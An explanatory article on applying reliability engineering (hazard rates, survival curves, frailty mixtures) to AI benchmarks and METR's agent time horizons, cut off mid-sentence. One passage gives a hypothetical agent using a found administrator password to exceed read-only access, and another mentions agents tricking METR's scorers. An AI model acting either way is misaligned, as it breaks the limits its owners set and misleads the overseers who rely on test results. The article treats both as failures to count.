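# Reliability Engineering Applied to AI Failures: Hazard Rates, Redundancy, Cascades and Where the Methods Break Down

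## What reliability engineering measures and what it assumes

Reliability engineering estimates how often systems fail and how long they run before failing. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers used the field's early mathematics to set profitable premiums. Engineers later applied the same methods to electronics, vehicles and power plants, and then to software. Statisticians now use them on artificial intelligence systems, including image classifiers, self-driving cars, chatbots and agents (programs in which a language model works through a task by calling software tools).

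Reliability is usually defined as the probability that a system performs its intended function under expected conditions for a stated period. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) identifies failure, time and environment as three elements of this definition. A benchmark usually specifies what counts as failure but is vague about time and environment. Its score is the share of test questions a model got right on one occasion, on inputs that somebody else chose. A reliability claim also has to specify how long the system will perform and in what use.

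### Faults, failures and exposure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms for how computing systems go wrong. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A fault can cause an error, which is a wrong internal state, and the error can then cause a failure. For example, a payroll program might have a mistake in how it handles leap years. This fault is dormant until somebody enters 29 February. That input activates it, the program holds a wrong total in memory (the error), and an employee receives the wrong pay (the failure). Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the bad value or never needs it.

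A language model can invent a court case without any mistaken line of code. The cause may be a gap in the training data, a training method that rewarded guessing, or a search tool that returned an outdated page, and people may disagree about which. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, which leaves room for such disagreement. An engineer can count the failure without settling its cause, as long as she defined failure before she started counting.

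Engineers divide a failure count by exposure, the amount of use over which the failures occurred, because the count alone means little. Exposure for a pump can be measured in hours. Hong and colleagues suggest the number of calls for algorithms and miles driven for self-driving cars, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adds task-hours and tool calls for agents. For systems that sit idle until needed, the natural unit is the demand, an occasion on which the system has to perform its function. An emergency shutdown valve has a probability of failure per demand, and so does a chatbot if each request counts as a demand. The same record can look better or worse depending on the unit. If an agent makes 30 tool calls per task, and one call in 3,000 fails and ruins its task, then about one task in 100 fails.

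### Survival and hazard

The survival function S(t) is the probability that no failure has occurred by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard rate h(t) is the rate of failure at t among the cases that have not yet failed. Suppose 950 of 1,000 devices reach the start of their thirteenth month and 19 of them fail during it. The hazard for that month is 19/950, or 2%, which excludes the 50 devices that failed earlier. "Time" can be any measure of exposure, including the number of steps an agent has taken.

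Each function determines the other. The hazard is the speed at which S falls, divided by what is left of S:

h(t) = −S′(t) / S(t) = −(d/dt) ln S(t)

Integrating from 0, where S = 1, gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du) = exp(−H(t))

where H(t) is the cumulative hazard. It is an accumulated rate and can exceed 1; when it reaches 1, about 37% of cases are still running. For a process that moves in separate steps the equivalent is a product, S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ), with hᵢ the probability of failing at step i after getting through all the earlier ones.

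Engineers usually assume one of a few shapes for h. The simplest is a constant hazard λ, which gives the exponential distribution, S(t) = exp(−λt). A unit with a constant hazard does not age, so one that has survived 1,000 hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was when new. Its mean time to failure is 1/λ, which people easily misread as a typical life. If λ is 0.01 per hour, the mean is 100 hours, but 63% of the units have failed by then.

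The Weibull distribution adds a shape parameter k, with S(t) = exp(−(t/a)^k), where a sets the time scale. The hazard falls when k is below 1, stays constant when k = 1 and rises when k is above 1. NIST gives the example of a car's fuel pump with k = 1.5 and a = 8,000 hours. If the pump runs 800 hours a year, its probability of failure within five years, or 4,000 hours, is 30% under this formula. The hazard at five years is 2.2 times the hazard at one year.

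The log-logistic distribution has the survival function S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/m)^b), where m is the median. For b above 1, its hazard rises to a peak and then declines, which suits processes where the risk of failure is highest early but not at the very start. Its survival curve also has a long tail.

| Form | Hazard over time | Still running at a tenth of the median | Still running at ten times the median |
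|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | flat | 93% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.5 | falls | 80% | 11% |
| Weibull, k = 1.5 | rises | 98% | below one in a billion |
| Log-logistic, b = 2 | rises, then falls | 99% | 1% |

All four rows have the same median, so a test that found only the median could not tell them apart. (An agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is a median of this kind.)

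The failure rate of a physical product often goes through several of these shapes in turn. NIST describes the "bathtub curve" that engineers have found across a wide variety of mechanical and electronic components. The failure rate starts high and falls for some weeks or months as defective units drop out, stays flat for a long time, then rises as materials wear out. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, applies this curve to AI. In its version, early failures come from design flaws and bad training data, random failures come from unexpected inputs, and wear-out is the decline in performance as the world moves away from the training data. The post illustrates each phase with a well-known incident but gives no failure rates, which are the evidence that established the curve for hardware. The wear-out comparison is also loose, because the model's inputs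 change rather than its weights, and they may change overnight or hardly at all.

Mean time between failures is a related figure for systems that people repair and put back into service. It is the operating time divided by the number of failures. NIST reserves "hazard rate" for first failures in a population of units that nobody repairs, and uses "rate of occurrence of failures" for repairable systems. Both cases arise with AI. A single run of a task can have a first failure, so a hazard rate makes sense for it. A chatbot service that answers 10,000 requests and gets 200 wrong keeps running after each error, so it has a rate of occurrence of failures instead.

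Tests also end before everything has failed, which statisticians call censoring. Suppose ten agents work on long tasks and the test stops after eight hours. Four have failed, after 1, 2, 3 and 6 hours, and six are still running. Averaging the four failure times gives three hours, which is far too low because it ignores the survivors. Under a constant hazard, the right estimate of the hazard rate is the number of failures divided by the total hours run by all ten agents. The failed agents ran for 12 hours and the survivors for 48, so there were 4 failures in 60 hours, which gives a mean time to failure of 15 hours. Estimates for other distributions also include the survivors. A failed agent enters the calculation through the probability of failing when it did, and a surviving agent through S(t) at the time the test stopped.

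### Many steps in a row

Engineers say that parts are in series when a system works only if all of them work. If the parts are independent, the system's reliability is the product of their reliabilities. A series of 100 independent steps that each succeed 99% of the time succeeds 36.6% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the series succeeds 90.5% of the time.

Discussions of AI agents often use this arithmetic. Multiplying the 99% rates doesn't require independence if each is the step's success rate among runs in which every earlier step succeeded, because the product is then the step-by-step survival formula. Independence is assumed when someone measures each step on its own and then multiplies the results.

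### Where the chance comes from

In hardware, the source of randomness is physical. Two bearings from one batch have different microscopic flaws, run at slightly different temperatures and wear out at different times. Software does not wear out, and every copy is identical. Given the same internal state and input, a deterministic program does the same thing every time, so a fault in it is systematic, meaning that it produces a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it recur.

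Software engineers nevertheless speak of failure probabilities, because nobody knows which input will arrive next. If one in 10,000 of the requests a program receives triggers a fault, its failure rate is one in 10,000. For a customer who never sends such requests, the same code has a failure rate of zero. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions it meets in use. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most faults that remain in large, complex software are "elusive" because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. Engineers struggle to reproduce these combinations, so in practice the program's failures can look as random as a bearing's.

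The profile matters more for machine learning. Hong and colleagues argue that an AI algorithm's performance depends more on its surroundings than traditional software's does, and they include the training data in the definition of the intended environment. An object that never appeared in training may therefore fall outside that environment.

Generative models reintroduce randomness that ordinary software had mostly removed. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. Gorbunova notes in *Why Generative AI Fails—and How Reliability Engineering Can Fix It* that ChatGPT will give different results to the same question. An agent's environment also varies, because tools time out and web pages change. Each input i therefore has a failure probability pᵢ that can lie anywhere between 0 and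 1, whereas in a deterministic program with its state held fixed, every pᵢ is either 0 or 1.

If input i makes up a share wᵢ of the operational profile and fails with probability pᵢ, the average failure rate is Σ wᵢpᵢ. A rate of 10% may mean that every input fails one time in ten, or that one input in ten always fails. The two cases differ when an input is retried. If attempts are independent given the input (conditional independence), the probability that three attempts all fail is Σ wᵢpᵢ³.

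| How failures fall across inputs | Average failure rate | All three attempts fail | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input fails one time in ten | 10% | 0.1% | 72.9% |
| One input in five fails half the time, the rest never | 10% | 2.5% | 82.5% |
| One input in ten always fails, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 90% |

Retrying fixes nearly all the failures in the top row, provided someone can tell a good answer from a bad one, but none in the bottom row. The bottom row is still the best of the three for a user who needs the same task to succeed every time, which is the "all-of-k" measure that Pan and colleagues recommend reporting. When inputs are pooled, attempts in the bottom row are far from independent, because after one failure on an input, the next attempt on that input is certain to fail.

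A single pass over a test set cannot distinguish these populations, but running each input twice can, because the share of inputs that fail both times is 1%, 5% and 10% respectively. Most benchmarks use only one pass. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) ran a sample of models ten times on *AA-Omniscience*, their 6,000-question test of factual knowledge, and justified using a single pass because the overall scores barely moved. That is a fair reason to trust the overall score from one pass, but it does not reveal the pᵢ. Even if all 6,000 questions failed independently one time in ten, the overall failure rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only about 0.4 percentage points.

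### What counts as a failure

So far, "failure" has meant something everyone would recognise. That is reasonable for a crashed disk but often not for a generated answer. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledged long before chatbots that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

Suppose a model faces 100 factual questions, answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20. Its failure rate can correctly be given as any of four figures, depending on what counts as a failure and which questions are included. The rate is 40% if the user needed an answer every time, and 20% if only a wrong answer does harm. It is 25% if we count wrong answers among the questions the model attempted, and 50% if we count them among the questions it did not answer correctly.

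The last of them is essentially what Jackson and colleagues call the hallucination rate. They divide the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have said that it did not know. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm that runs the benchmark, reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its maximum effort setting, down from 92% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy rose four points at the same time, so the improvement did not come from refusing questions Astra could have answered. Because the denominator excludes fully correct answers, the 51% is not the share of all Astra's answers that were wrong.

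Ranking models by this rate alone rewards abstention regardless of how much a model knows. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in autumn 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, so it must have abstained on nearly everything it did not know. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%. Its combined score, correct answers minus wrong ones as a percentage of all questions, was 43, which implies that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, or roughly seven in ten of those it did not get right. Which of the two is more reliable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. The combined score adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention. When Jackson and colleagues introduced it, a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of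 36.

*KGHaluBench (2026)* shows the effect of abstention by comparing two older, small models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a correct description 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%. The difference is that Llama declined to answer about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. Reliability engineers have long taken a similar view of machines that stop safely instead of producing erratic output. But abstentions should be counted separately, because a handoff only works if someone is there to take over, and another model in the same test declined 56% of the questions.

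The measured rate of a failure depends on the test set-up, even when the failure goes by the same name. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal benchmark, replaced it within hours with 2%, and then restored 4.2% for the same model. The company told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. Noise of that size is as large as the 4% rate itself. Two Stanford researchers complained to her that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of test items, which is needed to calculate an error bar.

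An agent can also reach the right result by a forbidden route. For example, an agent with permission only to read a customer's record might find an administrator's password, log in and correct the record. A test that checks only the final state would pass it. Pan and colleagues argue that failure must include unacceptable processes, such as unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use, as well as wrong outcomes. They also count a correct answer that follows an invalid argument as a failure. The rule on actions is much easier to apply, because a login leaves a record. Written reasoning may, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge, be a plausible story composed after the fact, so a grader who marks it sound may not have checked how the model got its answer.

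### What the calculations take for granted

A failure rate measured last month predicts next month's only if the system has not changed. For AI products, the system includes the instructions, the tools and the documents a model can search, and Pan and colleagues treat evidence as expired once any of these changes materially. A vendor can change the harness (the set of tools around the model) without changing the model's name. Forlini reports that the Arc Prize Foundation measured GPT-6 Astra at 99.9% on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a powerful harness and at 63% with the standard one.

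Estimating the risk per use also requires knowing the exposure, or how many times the systems ran. Hong and colleagues reviewed 126 incidents in a public database of AI failures, judged 72 of them relevant to reliability, and found that 29 of the 72 involved deaths or injuries. These figures reflect what newspapers report and can't be converted into a risk per use, because the database does not record how many times the systems ran without incident.

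The test inputs must represent the inputs in use, or the tester must know how to reweight them. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis updated its knowledge benchmark by removing saturated questions, which had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Most scores fell, even though no model had got worse. The harder set is better for comparing models, but neither version estimates how often a model will mislead a particular hospital or law firm, because its mix of questions differs from the benchmark's.

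Finally, failures must be independent, or depend on one another in a way the engineer knows and can model. With the hundred steps at 99% each, independent failures mean the whole task succeeds 36.6% of the time. If all the failures fall in the same 1% of runs, the task succeeds 99% of the time. If the failures never coincide, so that every run contains exactly one failed step, the task never succeeds. Each step has the same measured success rate in all three cases, so the engineer can distinguish them only with records of whole runs.

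## Reading an agent's success rate as a survival curve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, computes time horizons from its records of whole runs. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Success falls as tasks get longer, so a plot of success rate against task length, measured in human working time, looks like a survival curve whose median is the 50% horizon. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, and later Gus Hamilton fitted survival functions to METR's data. Much useful work needs an agent that succeeds 99% of the time, and how long a task an agent can complete at that rate depends heavily on which function is right.

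### How METR builds a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the suite of 228 tasks behind METR's estimates up to May 2026. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, and each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. METR pays professionals to make timed attempts, typically about four per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes at one hour and four hours would give a human time of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid timings and used an expert's figure instead.

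The agent then attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent tricked the scorer without doing the work, and correct those scores. Finally METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success on tasks of human length t, α is higher for more capable agents, and β is the drop in log-odds each time the length doubles. Success is 50% where the right-hand side is zero, so T50 = 2^(α/β). The same equation can be rearranged as

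p = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^b), with b = β / ln 2

which is the log-logistic survival function. When the slope b is 1 or less, its hazard falls from the very start.

The variable t is the time a human needs for the task, which has little to do with how long the agent runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The axis also mixes length with difficulty. METR leaves out work that is long only because it repeats, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem. A bearing test follows the same bearings from hour to hour, but METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones, so it may not show how risk changes within any one task.

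Human time also misses much of what makes a task hard for an agent. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. If repeated runs were independent given human time, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

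### Horizons in late 2026

METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019–2025.

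These horizons apply to work that a program can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. However, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

Estimates for the strongest models have been imprecise for most of 2026 because METR was running out of tasks that they failed. METR noted in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks driving its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there are few long tasks and that the human times for them are more often guesses. In May, METR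 added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

A month later METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on what the model could do. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, relying mainly on one model-training task and on information from Anthropic. Longer tasks should help measure the upper end, but timing people on a week's work is slow and expensive.

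The growth rate is more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis treating human times as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for failed human attempts, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

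### A half-life for agents

In 2025 Ord proposed the simplest survival function for these data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Success then halves with every additional T50 of task length:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

The hazard is ln 2 / T50 per human minute, where T50 is the 50% horizon, a half-life in the same sense as a radioactive isotope's.

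Ord argues for this form by treating a task as a series of equal, independent subtasks, so that the chance of success declines exponentially with the number of subtasks. Ord points out that the subtasks need not be equal, as long as the chance of completing any stretch of work depends only on how long it would take a human. One 60-minute task is then as risky as six 10-minute tasks in a row. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice to complete a two-day task. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

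The horizon for any other success rate p follows directly:

T_p = T50 × ln p / ln 0.5

So the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. After that, each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. Ord calculated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, an agent's 99% horizon would reach a given length about four years after its 50% horizon did.

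Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had measured at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. With that 50% horizon, a constant hazard implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He also drew exponential curves over METR's plots and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, better for some models and worse for others, while using one free parameter instead of two.

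Ord called the evidence "merely suggestive". He had made no formal statistical comparison of the two curves and did not know whether the pattern would hold on other tasks. He also noted in a footnote that if some tasks are riskier per minute than others, the pooled curve would have a falling hazard even if the hazard within every task were constant. His model also fit poorly for the people who had attempted METR's tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard implies about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

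### A hazard that falls with task length

Hamilton's reanalysis, in January 2026, used the Weibull distribution, which contains the constant hazard as a special case. In terms of the 50% horizon it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

With k = 1, this is Ord's half-life model. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every AI model, which means the hazard falls over time. The estimates were between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models, and about 0.37 for humans. The human figure fits the observation that had troubled Ord, since a median of an hour and a half with k = 0.37 gives a 22% success rate at 12 hours.

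Ord changed his mind within weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. He was convinced because every model's k was statistically significantly below 1. A better fit alone would have proved little, he noted, because a distribution with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as its special case. The agreement across models is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, since METR tested them on largely the same tasks, and a peculiarity of the suite would push all the estimates in the same direction.

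According to Ord, k has changed little as models have improved, and the progress has come from changes in the other Weibull parameter, the scale, which lower the hazard at every task length. Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled him because its 50% horizon was very long but its 80% horizon was only average. A lower, more human value of k would produce that pattern, yet the model's estimated k was about the same as other agents'. He suspected noise, because there is little data on any single model.

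If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon but the person had a lower k, the person would succeed more often on very long tasks and less often on very short ones, so a lower k is not always better.

The Weibull fits better than a constant hazard, but Ord reports that it fits about as well as METR's own log-logistic curve, with the log-logistic slightly ahead. He still leaned slightly towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible before looking at the data.

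### Three curves with the same median

The table shows the three functions for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, using k = 0.6 for the Weibull and a slope of 0.8 for the log-logistic.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success at 120 minutes | Success at 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 52 seconds | 19 minutes | 25% | 0.4% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 3 seconds | 9 minutes | 35% | 9% |
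| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 12 seconds | 11 minutes | 36% | 16% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves are almost indistinguishable at 120 minutes and differ by two minutes at the 80% level. At the 99% level they differ by a factor of nearly four, and the constant-hazard curve is even further away.

The reason is how each function behaves on short tasks. Under a constant hazard, the probability of failure is roughly proportional to task length, so a tenfold cut in failures requires a task one-tenth as long. Under the Weibull, failure is roughly proportional to t^0.6, so the task must be 46 times shorter. Under the log-logistic, it is proportional to t^0.8, so the task must be 18 times shorter. Each extra nine of reliability shortens the task by the same factor again. At 99.9%, the Weibull horizon in this example is 0.07 seconds. No task takes a person so little time, so the formula is plainly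 no longer meaningful there.

The size of the gap also depends on the fitted slopes. If the log-logistic slope were 1 instead of 0.8, the Weibull's 99% horizon would be about one-twelfth of the log-logistic one. Ord gives a ratio of one-twentieth for Hamilton's fits.

With the same shapes, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, would have a 99% horizon of 35 minutes under a constant hazard, 2 minutes under the Weibull and 8 minutes under the log-logistic. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the shape stays the same, the 99% horizon reaches a given length 22 months after the 50% horizon does under a constant hazard, 37 months after under the Weibull and 30 months after under the log-logistic.

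METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a trend similar to those at 50% and 80%. This is reasonable, since Ord quotes doubling times of 212 and 213 days for those two in the original data. But the expectation covers only the speed of growth. All three functions are compatible with every horizon doubling together, yet they give different lengths for today's 99% horizon.

Published 80% horizons cannot settle which survival curve fits best either. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a collection of forum posts, quotes METR's 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 137 minutes. Given that 50% horizon, a constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, a Weibull with k = 0.6 about 21, and a log-logistic with slope 0.8 about 24. The log-logistic comes closest, but METR read both horizons off a fitted log-logistic curve, so a close match is expected. The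 same problem affects Ord's earlier comparison for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fair test has to use data from the individual runs.

### How many easy tasks it would take

The obvious way to tell the three models apart is to test the agent on very easy tasks. On tasks that take a person one minute, the agent in the table would fail 1.1% of the time under a constant hazard, 3.6% under the log-logistic and 5.8% under the Weibull. A tester would need about 700 different one-minute tasks to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the log-logistic from the Weibull at the usual 5% significance level, and a little over 200 to distinguish the constant hazard from the log-logistic. These estimates are optimistic because they treat the 50% horizon and the slopes as known exactly. METR's whole suite had 228 tasks of all lengths.

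Running 120 tasks six times each would be less informative than running 700 different tasks, because repeated runs of one task usually have the same outcome, as Nguyen and Fithian found. The number of tasks needed grows quickly as reliability rises. If an agent fails one task in 10,000, a test of 10,000 tasks will contain one failure on average and has a 37% chance of containing none.

Broken tasks are as serious a problem as small samples. If 2% of the one-minute tasks had a faulty scorer that rejected every answer, an agent that really followed the log-logistic would appear to fail 5.6% of the time, almost exactly the Weibull figure. METR lists this sensitivity among its reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon, along with the number of tasks needed and the difficulty of designing and timing very short ones.

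Perhaps no smooth curve of this kind is right. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible one, which predicted held-out results better, mainly for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. All three of the 80% horizons in the table fall inside that range, where a small change in measured success can move the horizon by many minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the length of the longest in the suite.

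## Why the curve does not show how risk changes during a task

METR's curve compares different tasks, and if some are harder than others, it can have a falling hazard even when the risk stays the same, or rises, within every task. Ord took the falling hazards in Hamilton's Weibull fits to mean that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", but differences in difficulty between tasks could also explain them.

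### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

Suppose that at every task length, half of the tasks have a constant hazard of 2 per hour of human time and the other half 0.1 per hour. An agent would complete 52.0% of one-hour tasks and 41.9% of two-hour tasks. If the pooled hazard were constant, an agent that completed 52.0% of one-hour tasks would complete 27.0% of two-hour tasks.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Overall success | Pooled hazard per hour |
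|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.05 |
| 1 hour | 13.5% | 90.5% | 52.0% | 0.35 |
| 2 hours | 1.8% | 81.9% | 41.9% | 0.14 |
| 4 hours | 0.03% | 67.0% | 33.5% | 0.10 |

The pooled hazard falls by a factor of ten, although no task's hazard changes. It falls because easy tasks make up a growing share of the agent's successes, from 87% at one hour to 98% at two.

Statisticians call an unobserved factor of this kind frailty. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) applied it to human lifespans in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* and concluded that standard life tables underestimate how fast individuals age, because frail people die first and leave a hardier population behind. Vaupel and Yashin (1983) collected everyday examples in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*. In one, the rate at which released prisoners reoffend falls with time, which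 could mean that each person gradually reforms, or that one group reoffends quickly and another hardly ever does. Even the bathtub curve can come from a mixture. If some devices are defective and have a high constant hazard, while the rest have a hazard that rises steadily, the pooled failure rate falls and then rises, though no device becomes safer with age.

*How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates* (Gurland and Sethuraman, 1994) shows that a pooled hazard can fall even when the hazards of most units rise. Gurland and Sethuraman credit Proschan (1963) with the well-known case in which the pooled hazard falls although each unit's hazard is constant. In one of their own examples, 70% of the units follow a Weibull distribution with k = 1.5, whose hazard rises, and the other 30% have a low constant hazard. The pooled hazard starts to fall while half of the Weibull units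 are still running. They warn engineers who combine data from several sources to get a larger sample that the combined data may show the opposite trend from most of the units.

Ord had raised this possibility for AI tasks in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and Hamilton's fits did not rule it out. The success rate on another two-hour task from the same mixture is 41.9% whatever the cause, but the cause matters to someone supervising a run. If the risk falls as the agent proceeds, she should watch the beginning most closely. If the curve instead comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, a hard task is as risky in its third hour as in its first, so if she knows the task is hard, she should watch all of it.

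METR's tasks differ in difficulty, which would explain why every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs that Nguyen and Fithian examined. Eight independent runs of a task with a 50% chance of success would all have the same outcome less than 1% of the time. A given agent must therefore be nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail at most tasks. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this with a correlation between runs of the same task, which gives less weight to tasks that an agent attempted many times, because the extra runs are largely redundant.

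Tasks that an agent solves on some attempts and fails on others may be more common on other benchmarks. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, which uses a test of general assistants and a simulated airline help desk, reports that agents that can solve a task often fail to do so consistently.

It is harder to say how widely METR's tasks vary in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks picked at random, because the hard tasks lower the average success rate. METR's own figure was 15 minutes. A METR researcher argued that this figure should be closer to the horizon for random tasks, because METR's curve pools every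 task of a given length. Moss, who had described it as the horizon for a task of average difficulty, conceded the mistake. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons for recent AI models about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that errors in the estimated human times were being included as differences in difficulty in Moss's model.

### Which hazards fit the same curve

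In November 2026, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out exactly what a horizon curve implies about the hazard inside each task. The paper assumes that the cumulative hazard of task i is

Hᵢ(t) = Zᵢ (t/s)^k

where Zᵢ is the task's frailty, s sets the time scale and k is the Weibull shape within a task. The chance of completing the task is exp(−Hᵢ(t)), and the horizon curve S(t) is the average of that chance over all tasks of length t. Frailty can have any distribution, as long as it is the same at every length.

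Under this model, the fitted shape gives only a minimum for the within-task k. A log-logistic curve with slope b is compatible with any k of at least b, and a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with any k of at least 0.6. Mixing tasks of different difficulty can make the pooled hazard fall faster than the hazards inside the tasks, or fall while they rise, but it can't do the reverse. More data of the same kind would not rule out a rising hazard within tasks, because even a perfectly measured Weibull or log-logistic curve is compatible with one.

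Hamilton's estimates of the Weibull shape for the leading models, between 0.6 and 0.9, are consistent with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during a task. Zhao also simulated tasks that all had constant hazards but differed in difficulty, and fitted a single Weibull curve to the results. The fitted shape was 0.53, below Hamilton's range.

The published horizons alone are enough for a rough check. For a log-logistic curve, the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/b), so b is at most 1 exactly when the ratio is at most a quarter. With METR's figures of 25 and 137 minutes for GPT-5, the ratio is 0.18 and b is about 0.8. Constant, falling or rising hazards could all have produced that curve. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 and 59 minutes give a ratio of 0.254, which is almost on the boundary. A ratio clearly above a quarter would fit only a rising hazard, provided that the rest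 of Zhao's model held.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same task give information that the curve leaves out. In the mixture above, two runs of an easy one-hour task both succeed 81.9% of the time, and two runs of a hard one both succeed 1.8% of the time. Overall, both runs succeed 41.9% of the time, well above the 27.0% expected if the runs were independent. A single run at two hours has exactly the same success rate of 41.9%.

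The match follows from the constant hazard. If the runs are independent once the task is fixed, the chance that both succeed is exp(−2Hᵢ(t)), so a second run doubles the cumulative hazard. When the hazard is constant, doubling the length of the task also doubles the cumulative hazard. For other shapes, the length has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/k):

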